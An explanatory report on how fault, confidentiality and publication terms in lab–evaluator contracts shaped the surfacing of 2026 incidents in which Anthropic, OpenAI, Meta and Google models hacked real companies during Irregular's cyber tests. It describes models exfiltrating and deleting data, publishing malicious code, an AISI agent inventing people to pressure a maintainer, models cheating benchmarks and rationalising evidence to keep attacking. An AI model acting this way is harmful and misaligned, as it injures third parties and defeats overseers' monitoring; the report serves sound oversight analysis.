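# How Fault Allocation in Outsourced AI Testing Contracts Affects Whether Incidents Surface

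## Who tests AI models for the labs, and how does a failed test become known?

In outsourced AI testing, an organisation other than the developer (the evaluator) examines an AI model, usually before its release. The companies that build the most advanced models (the labs) commission these tests to learn what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators work under contracts, and commercial contracts of this kind commonly include terms on fault allocation, which set out who counts as responsible if something goes wrong and who bears the cost.

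Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests by the same evaluator, as Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). People outside the lab and the evaluator can seldom discover such an event themselves. The contract terms that assign blame and costs may therefore matter to outsiders too, because they may affect whether anyone finds, reports and publishes a failure.

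### The evaluators

Labs test their own models at length and also bring in outside testers, partly to check their own work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives as reasons protection against "self-confirmation" and the trust that outside results can earn. Outside partners also offer more diverse test scenarios than a lab could build alone, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Outside testing is largely voluntary for the labs, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

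Evaluators differ most visibly in who funds them. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, is a paid vendor. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading labs, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the labs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models from several labs.

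These categories are not clear-cut. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. AISI plans to have METR, which it helps fund, review a failure in AISI's own testing. Refusing a lab's money also does not make an assessor free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

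### What each side brings to a test

Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario in which it must break into another machine to find a piece of secret information, the flag. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* describes the simplest versions as involving one server that runs vulnerable code. More elaborate versions, often called cyber ranges, simulate a whole company network.

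The lab supplies the model, which the evaluator usually reaches over a connection to the lab's own servers. The evaluator normally supplies the test environment, including the computers, the network and the fictional target company. Who writes the instructions varies. AISI set its own task prompt in the tests described below. In the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, Irregular ran the network and chose the fictional target's name, but Anthropic supplied the prompt, which incorrectly told the model that it had no internet access.

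A test also produces a transcript, which records the model's written reasoning, its commands and the replies it got, and network logs, which record the traffic. The lab, the evaluator or both may have these records. Anthropic could search transcripts of tests run in Irregular's environments, but OpenAI grants some testers "zero-data retention", which means the lab keeps no copy of what passes through the model. The evaluator may then have the only full record.

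Someone has to read the test records, preferably while the test is still running. Of all the work involved, this is the easiest for each organisation to leave to the other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that monitoring is also hard for the evaluator, because ordinary security tools flag nearly everything a model is supposed to do in a hacking test.

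### Why cyber tests run with safeguards off

Publicly released models come with classifiers, automatic filters that block requests and actions such as writing malware. Evaluators often test cyber capability with these filters off. To decide how strong its safeguards should be, a lab needs to know what the underlying model can do, and a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. OpenAI has had outside cybersecurity testers test its models with the filters on and off.

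When a model is tested without its classifiers, the test environment has to contain attacks that the classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic found afterwards that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three main break-ins from Irregular's environments. It also said that escapes are more likely in cyber tests because these tests reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. Irregular said the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. That is rare, but testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

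Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a test without internet access can lose the realism that made it worth running. Anthropic now asks its cyber testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, and monitor each run live. It also wants boundaries phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions, since a description may turn out to be wrong.

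### Failures, incidents and near misses

An **evaluation failure** is a test that breaks its intended limits or gives a misleading result. An **incident** is an evaluation failure that harms someone outside the test or could easily have done so. A **near miss** is an incident in which the harm did not happen. Others use these terms more loosely. METR (2026) used "near-misses" for two occasions when outside attackers targeted its systems, once stealing an access key and once probing its infrastructure. Neither occasion involved an evaluation failure, so neither is a near miss as defined here.

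The first case is a test environment that leaks. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the invented company shared its name with a real internet domain, and the network had an open path to the outside. In four runs, an Anthropic model used that path to attack the real organisation, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. This is both an evaluation failure and an incident, whether or not the model thought the target was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that claim as too strong in September, after finding that the models had reasoned their way past considerable evidence to the contrary. A leak can also be harmless. Anthropic's review of its internal tests found several faulty sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that models had made use of without compromising anything outside. Those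 are evaluation failures, and whether any was a near miss depends on how close the model came to someone else's systems.

A test can also fail by producing a wrong score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts and found that models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Other problems can make a score too low. When AISI staff analysed 6,390 test transcripts, they found two such problems: refusals and faults in the tools the model had to use. A misleading score is an evaluation failure but not ordinarily an incident. It would lead to harm only if a lab relied on it and released the model with too little protection, and someone then misused the model. The case for calling it an incident would be much stronger if a release decision depended on one broken test.

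One incident can be both a security breach and a spoiled test score. According to OpenAI, models in an internal test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the solutions to the test from there. No outside evaluator ran that test.

The third case is a breach that people stopped in time. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took action against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. In the most serious, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but judged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. That makes the case a near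 miss, although a stricter reader could count the maintainer's wasted time, or the breach of the hosting platform's terms of service, as minor harm.

This case also strains the definition of an evaluation failure. AISI had opened the internet on purpose, so nothing leaked. Instead, the agents went beyond the list of systems they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models accounted for two of the 19 actions, the prompt named the networks in scope but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. "Intended limits" therefore has to include limits that the evaluator had in mind but did not fully write down. Two parties in a dispute over money could easily disagree about what those limits were.

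### The four stages of surfacing

An incident surfaces in four stages: detection, notice to the contract partner, notice to victims and authorities, and publication. The process can stall at any stage, and different people hold the information at each one.

Failed tests are detected by whoever has the records and checks them. At AISI, the evaluator noticed first, when its general security monitoring flagged odd data transfers. In the tests that used Irregular's environments, a lab, Anthropic, found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 old test runs. Victims are poor at detecting these incidents. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, the two it could reach at the time had noticed nothing. In the AISI case, the maintainer did spot the malicious code, but the attack appeared to come from people who were in fact invented, and nothing linked it to a test. Searching the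 records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which came to light only in August. One type of monitor that Anthropic later tested would have missed the most worrying of the four, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

**Notice to the contract partner** can come from either side. The side that has not yet been told may hold records that would show how far the damage goes. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, the day before both published. Where one evaluator serves several labs, a fault found in one lab's test may affect the others, and secrecy makes it harder to warn them. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the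 lab but leaves fewer people in a position to notice that two labs' tests share a flaw.

**Notice to victims and authorities** depends on the lab and the evaluator, since their transcripts may be the only evidence connecting a strange login to an AI test. Notifying people can take some effort. For example, AISI went through GitHub, which hosted the software project, to reach the users its agents had approached. Much less is public about contact with the authorities. Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when asked whether law enforcement had contacted them.

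Before an incident becomes public, the lab, the evaluator and the victims may all know about it, and any of them could in principle disclose it. In practice, the lab often has the most control over publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing its research. Irregular withheld its own account until all the customers concerned had commented, which it said was out of respect for their processes. A government institute has more freedom to publish, and AISI did so a week after detection. The public learns last and depends on what others disclose. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz gave the labs credit for coming forward but wrote that there was no way outside the labs to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

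### Cause, fault and liability

Causing a failure, being at fault for it and having to pay for it are separate matters that are often confused. Cause is a question of fact, and a failure usually has several causes. The leaking environment had at least five: an open network path, an unlucky choice of name, a prompt that didn't limit where the model could search, a model that kept searching, and two organisations that didn't read their logs closely enough. Fault is a judgement that somebody fell short of a standard. Someone is negligent if they owe others a duty to take reasonable care and injure them by failing to take it. For breach of contract, the standard is the promise itself, so an evaluator that promised a sealed network and delivered an open one has generally broken its contract, however careful it was. Usually only the other party to the contract can sue over that breach. The company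 whose database the model copied had not signed the contract, so it would ordinarily have to show negligence or find another legal ground.

Liability, the duty to pay, can fall on a party that was not at fault. If a lab has promised to cover its evaluator's losses, the lab pays even when the evaluator is wholly at fault. Public statements of responsibility do not settle who was legally at fault or who would pay a victim. Anthropic announced that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment about repairs, in keeping with the engineering custom of reviewing failures without assigning blame.

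## What happened when one evaluator's test environment failed for four labs in 2026?

Irregular has described the break-ins by Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models as one issue in its own test environment. The four companies therefore faced much the same failure by the same supplier, but they differed widely in how soon they made it public. Outsiders can work out roughly when each party learned of the failure and when it spoke, but usually not why it waited, because none of the companies' contracts with Irregular appears to be public.

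### January to July: nobody notices

The earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, in a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic dates the next break-ins to April. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. In early July, a pre-release version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's website, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. OpenAI's statement gave no date for its model's break-in. Irregular's environments therefore had a path to the open internet at least some of the time over about six months.

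Anthropic wrote that neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic could vouch only for itself, but Irregular gave a compatible account. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name does not match a real one, but in this case they missed a little-known domain.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own cyber evaluations on July 23 for signs that its models had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the end of July 24, the second day of the search, it had identified three incidents from evidence that had been in the transcripts since the spring.

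### Late July and August: three labs disclose

On Monday, July 27, the next working day after July 24, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It had still not reached one of them when it published. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. According to Constantin, Irregular has since said that in late July it told all the developers concerned, which would include Meta and Google.

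Anthropic published its account on July 30 and named Irregular. OpenAI followed on August 4 with a statement that also covered a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Meta's case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-in on August 5.

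On August 7 Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any other client, though by its own later account it had notified Google about a week earlier. Its spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing, that the three known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were no "current open issues". The spokesperson would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. Semafor reported the same day that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests.

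Irregular published its own account later in August, with no total number of incidents and no dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not have disproved anything in the account.

### September to November: a fourth incident and a fourth lab

Anthropic's first search had covered 141,006 test runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a batch in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across that batch, which included the January break-in, in August while assembling material for METR's review of the incidents. Preparing for an outside review thus led Anthropic to discover an incident before the reviewer had reported anything.

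Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the January case on September 9 and reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's models, but the search did not cover tests whose records Anthropic does not hold.

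Google confirmed its own case on September 18. It was responding to a Wall Street Journal report, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few AI labs that had not already disclosed a security lapse. Irregular publicly tied all four labs to the same issue only after Google's confirmation.

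On November 3 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the plainest explanation so far, telling Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day. EconoTimes reported that he also mentioned time pressure.

### The harm

The company whose name matched Irregular's invented target suffered the worst harm Anthropic found. The model took credentials and reached the company's live database. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had not mentioned any deletion.

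In another incident, an Anthropic model published malicious code in a public software registry. The code was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic has said less about the January case. It reported that the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and its preliminary view is that the case was no more severe than the other three.

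The other labs reported less damage. OpenAI's model exploited a weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI said Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta's model accessed information and changed a website's database. Google's model guessed some login details and found others that were public. Google said the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

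Adding up the victims in each lab's account could count the same organisation more than once. Irregular wrote that several labs' models targeted the same real domain.

The break-ins were rare. Anthropic's July search found them in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate understates the risk in Irregular's environments because the total also includes tests by others.

### How each party described the cause

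Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that each side had a different idea of what the other was providing. It also listed things that both could have done, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and reading the logs as the tests ran. Elsewhere in the same report, it used the more neutral word "misconfiguration".

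OpenAI wrote of "a testing-environment misconfiguration" and described the environment as Irregular's, but did not say who had misconfigured it. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust the testing procedures.

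Meta still faced questions after it blamed a supplier. In a letter of August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) repeated the company's explanation but asked about Meta's own safeguards, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced protections. The senator evidently thought that a company should answer for how its tests are run even when it outsources them.

Irregular accepted that its environment had been at fault but was less clear about how. It attributed the matching name to "human oversight", said that the real domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward pointed out that these are three different explanations: a failure of process, something close to bad luck, and a problem of timing. They call for different remedies, and Irregular's proposal to check names again before each run would mainly help with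 the timing problem.

Irregular also wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the labs' disclosures therefore did not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both companies could be right if Irregular meant the shared environment, but "scenario" was then a poor word for it. Woodward objected that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. The number of incidents could affect what a party owes as well as its reputation, since a contract may cap liability per event.

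The two companies also stressed different parts of the instructions. Irregular said that its materials gave the models the target's internal addresses, and that the models that attacked the real domain did so without being told to. Anthropic said that the prompt did not limit where the model could look. Both statements can be true, because a tester can tell a model where the target is without telling it that everything else is off limits. But each company emphasised the fact that made its own conduct look better, or in Anthropic's case its model's conduct.

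It is unclear whether Irregular left the connection open by accident or because somebody thought the client wanted it. The word "misunderstanding" could describe either. Irregular says the access was unintentional and has promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Lahav's later remark about unconfigured controls fits an accident better, but it doesn't identify who was supposed to check.

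Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and linked this promise to a "blameless postmortem culture". This let it start on repairs without first agreeing with Irregular on their shares of the fault, and Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners. It still described what Irregular had got wrong.

### Anthropic changes its mind

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to a "harness and operational failure" and less to an alignment failure. The harness is the software and setup around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic inferred, largely from the models' written reasoning, that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline.

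Over the next six weeks its researchers tested that explanation. In one method, called resampling, they restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious code, continued even though it acknowledged a greater chance of harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to identify the system as real.

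Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued the task recklessly and had shown "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also took back some of the credit it had given in July to the internal research model, which had stopped its attack after realising the target was real. In most of the reruns that model kept going, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

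Some of the results suggested causes other than the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that better instructions would have helped. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The September assessment therefore kept the causes given in the July account and added another.

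The July account had suited Anthropic commercially, since it placed most of the failure in an environment another company built and little of it in the product Anthropic sells. To its credit, Anthropic corrected the account itself, even though the correction made its own models look worse. It acknowledged that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

Anthropic published quickly and was partly wrong about the cause, which is a good reason not to treat a first report as a finding of fault. A company that had to be right about the cause before publishing would have been slower, and it would be even more tempted to wait if its first report could also determine who pays. Other early judgements deserve similar caution. Google said in September that it did not consider its model's behaviour to be misalignment. If Google based that on what the model wrote about its own beliefs,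 the conclusion has the same weakness as Anthropic's in July. Irregular's view in August that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, although Anthropic is unsure how far such simulations apply to the real world.

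### Where the time went

For most of the parties, detection took much longer than disclosure. The table compares the intervals and includes the AI Security Institute's own incident.

| Whose models or tests | When the break-ins happened | How the party learned | First public statement | Time from learning to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 | About six days |
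| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Preparing files for METR, August | September 9 | One to six weeks |
| OpenAI | No date given | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | Six days |
| Meta | Early July | Notice from Irregular, late July | August 5 | About a week |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular, late July | September 18 | About seven weeks |
| AISI | July 25–28 | Its own security monitoring, July 28 | August 4 | Seven days |

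The dates on which Meta and Google learned of their cases come from Irregular's account. Either lab may have noticed something earlier in its own records, though neither has said so.

If Anthropic is right that nobody knew of the open connection, neither company was concealing it in the months before late July, and a confidentiality or notice clause would not have affected whether it was reported. The contract could still have mattered by settling who had to verify the isolation and who had to read the logs. Either an unclear division of this work or one side's neglect of a clear one would explain why neither company read its records closely enough.

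A smaller episode at METR, a theft rather than a failed evaluation, illustrates how a loss can go unnoticed when the party best placed to notice it isn't paying for it. In March, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and ran up usage worth about $600,000 over three weeks before anyone recognised the theft. METR (2026) gave several reasons for the delay: its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, its dashboard left out some of the relevant requests, and the model developer had provided the usage free of charge, so METR had no bill to limit it.

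Once someone had found the break-ins, the companies notified one another fairly quickly. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell Irregular, and Irregular took two more to tell OpenAI. Anthropic contacted the victims the same day it told Irregular. Google said it had made sure the three companies were aware, and Irregular said the affected parties had been notified, but neither gave a date in those statements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google's victims waited days or weeks. This gap matters more than the date of the press coverage, because victims cannot change their passwords or check for damage until they know about the break-in.

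### What the staggered publication can show

So far, there is no public evidence that a confidentiality clause or any other contract term explains the seven weeks between Anthropic's disclosure and Google's, though one could have played a part. Google may have spent the time investigating, thought that a break-in without damage did not call for a public statement, or simply preferred to say nothing.

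Anthropic published within a week and named Irregular as the evaluator, which shows only that its arrangements with Irregular did not prevent it from doing so. Anthropic may have had Irregular's consent, since the two worked on the review together, or it may not have needed consent. Differences between the four labs' contracts might partly explain why one lab took six days and another seven weeks, but the contracts could not explain this if they were all similar.

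In August, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment, though Irregular later said that Google was affected by the same issue and had known since late July. Perhaps Irregular did not count Google as relevant to the scenario it was describing. Elsewhere in the same post, it wrote more cautiously that "some of the relevant parties" had been able to complete their disclosures. Still, a reader in August would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the list of affected labs was complete.

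An evaluator in that position may keep quiet about a client because it promised to, because it wants to keep the client's business, or because its lawyers worry about claims from victims. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. The case does show that the evaluator, which had the best view across all four labs, left it to each lab to go public, and that two of the four did so only as journalists were reporting the story.

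The labs' disclosures also had effects beyond their own cases. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its files, although the two incidents had different causes and no evaluator in common. Anthropic's search led to Irregular's notices to the other labs. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, the open connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. A lab deciding whether to publish has little reason to consider that benefit, because most of it goes to others.

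### A government evaluator's incident

The AI Security Institute's incident, in which the agents had internet access by design, came to light the same week. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every related run within an hour. The activity had lasted about three days.

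AISI described its own mistakes in some detail. The agents were caught by general-purpose monitoring that was not built for evaluations. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had also once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It named the models, counted the actions and published a technical report. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

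AISI's account is much fuller than Irregular's, and AISI has no paying lab customers to offend. But AISI was not faster at every stage. It took six days to tell OpenAI what had happened, three times as long as Irregular took after hearing from Anthropic. Its incident was also easier to detect, because traffic through Tor stands out, whereas an attack on a weak website looks much like the attacks a hacking test is supposed to produce. And AISI found no resulting harm, so it had less to fear from being open than a company whose environment had led to the copying and deletion of somebody's data. One comparison cannot separate the effect of public funding from these other differences.

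### The reviews that have not appeared

Several promised accounts could still fill the gaps, most importantly METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents. Under the agreement Anthropic announced on September 9, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial eight-week term would have ended by early November, but the agreement included an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. No report on the incidents appears to be public as of early December 2026.

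In the meantime, METR has published two other pieces on Anthropic that readers could mistake for the investigation. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of the company's risk report, using only the report itself. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR has also checked its own tests. In August it said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update.

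In early August, Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, but it still had no publication date on November 3. Meta was investigating its case in August and planned to release more information afterwards, SiliconANGLE reported. Meta has since said that its security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity, but it does not appear to have published a full report. The public explanation of why the isolation failed is still Lahav's statement that nobody had configured the controls and that Irregular was short of time.

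## What do contracts between labs and evaluators say about fault, secrecy and publication?

Most contracts between labs and evaluators are private, but commercial service contracts tend to use the same few clauses. Labs and evaluators have also published some of their terms, mostly on secrecy and publication. An invented case shows how the clauses work. A lab pays an evaluator $500,000 a year for hacking tests. One of the evaluator's test environments is connected to the internet by an open path, and the lab's model uses it to break into a freight company and delete customer records. The freight company puts its losses at $2 million.

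### Who pays

An **indemnity** is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims, usually claims by outsiders. If the evaluator has indemnified the lab against claims arising from faults in the evaluation environment, and the freight company sues the lab, the evaluator has to reimburse the lab for its legal costs and whatever it ends up paying. If the lab has instead indemnified the evaluator against claims arising from the model's conduct, the lab has to cover the evaluator's losses from those claims. A contract can contain both promises. Both would apply in the freight case, since the environment leaked and the model attacked, and the two companies would have to argue about which caused the loss. Anything either of them had written about the cause in the first week could be used in that argument.

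An indemnity usually comes with conditions, some of which encourage disclosure while others discourage it. The party that wants cover must tell the payer promptly about a claim, or it may lose some or all of the cover. Often it must also let the payer run the defence, and must not admit liability or settle without the payer's consent. These conditions are reasonable for the payer, which can't defend a claim it hasn't heard of and doesn't want to pay because someone else admitted fault. In the freight case, an evaluator indemnified by the lab would have to pass on the freight company's letter within days, and could then put its cover at risk by writing back that the break-in was its own mistake.

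So an indemnity encourages notice to the contract partner but can get in the way of notice to victims and of publication. Even that encouragement is limited, because the duty to give notice often starts only with a claim, and the freight company can't make a claim about a break-in that it hasn't noticed or can't connect to a test. Under some clauses, the duty starts earlier, with any event likely to lead to a claim. A ban on admissions doesn't necessarily prevent the evaluator from sharing facts. The evaluator could tell the freight company that traffic from a test reached the company's server between two and five in the morning without admitting that it owes anything. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sending that message, because the freight company would then know whom to sue.

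A **liability cap** limits how much one party can owe the other. Many caps equal a year's fees, so the evaluator here would owe the lab at most $500,000. The freight company never agreed to the cap, so it can still pursue the lab or the evaluator for the full $2 million if it has legal grounds. If the lab pays that sum and the cap applies to the evaluator's indemnity, the lab gets back a quarter of it.

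Small differences in the wording of a cap can greatly change what an evaluator owes. If the cap is $500,000 per event and the model breaks into three companies through the same open path, the evaluator could owe $1.5 million if the break-ins count as three events, or $500,000 if they count as one. Contracts often leave breaches of confidentiality outside the cap to protect trade secrets. Under such a contract, an evaluator would owe the lab at most $500,000 for leaving the network open, but might owe much more for telling the public about it without permission.

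### Who does the work, and who forgives mistakes

A **shared-responsibility clause** assigns each safety task to one party or to both. The idea is familiar from cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and the customer secures what it runs on them. In the freight case, the clause might have required the evaluator to block internet access and test the block, the lab to write a prompt that matched the real set-up, and both to read the logs within a day. The clause is most useful before anything goes wrong, because two companies listing their tasks will notice any that neither has taken on. It is least reliable for tasks assigned to both, since each company may assume that the other is reading the logs. The clause also makes fault easier to prove after an incident.

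Under a **no-blame clause**, the parties give up most claims against each other for errors, but usually not for deliberate or extreme misconduct. If one of the evaluator's engineers forgot to close the network path, the lab could not sue the evaluator for the weeks of testing it lost. It could sue if the engineer had known about the path and hidden it. Construction and spaceflight companies have used versions of this clause. The freight company keeps any claim it has against the lab and the evaluator. The clause therefore gives those two less reason to hide the mistake from each other, but they have as much reason as before to hide it from the freight company.

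### Who may speak, and who must

A **confidentiality clause** bars each party from passing on what it learns from the other. In AI testing this can include the existence of an unreleased model, its test results and the transcripts. Such clauses usually allow disclosures required by law, but not necessarily voluntary warnings. So the evaluator might need the lab's consent to tell the freight company which model had been on the company's server. If the evaluator then found the same open path in a second lab's tests, it could probably warn that lab about the test environment, because the evaluator owns that environment. But explaining how serious the problem was would be harder without describing what the first lab's model had done.

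A clause on the **right to publish** sets out what the evaluator can make public and how much control the lab has over the text. It may require the lab's approval, let the lab delete particular passages, or only give the lab time to comment. Suppose the evaluator sends the lab a draft report on the freight break-in and hears nothing for 30 days. The evaluator can then publish if the contract gives the lab 30 days to object, but not if it requires the lab's approval.

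A clause on **notice of incidents** requires one party to tell the other about certain events within a set time. For example, each company might have 24 hours to notify the other after learning that a model has reached an outside system. In the freight case, the 24 hours would start when somebody read the log and understood it, even if nobody had made a claim. If the clause covered only confirmed security breaches, a company could investigate for weeks before it had to tell its partner. Under either version, nobody has to tell the freight company unless the clause also requires notice to outsiders.

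### What METR can publish

METR's terms are the best documented, because METR tells readers how much control a lab had over a publication. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues were in a weaker position in October because Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes but kept all their conclusions.

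Readers see only the reviews that a lab allowed, so they may not know that it vetoed others. A redaction at least leaves a gap that the evaluator may be able to point out.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given up its veto over the work of a METR team that now has access much like an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a team of six with company equipment and office space. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported that Anthropic cannot block what the team publishes.

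Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. The most detailed account of these terms is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR's assessments can cover incidents as well as risks and general practices. Redactions of privileged communications could matter more for incidents, because a company that has damaged somebody's database is likely to consult its lawyers early.

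Under the arrangement, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Its separate agreement with METR about the 2026 break-ins likewise allows employees to share confidential information. Without that permission, an employee who told the investigators that nobody had read a log might breach a duty of secrecy.

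On November 5, METR reported broader redaction rights in its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The same terms applied to a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

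"Any non-public information" covers far more than a few narrow categories. METR may have done the November work under a separate agreement, or the categories announced in October may be broader than they sound. Outsiders can't tell, so they don't know which rule will apply to METR's report on the break-ins.

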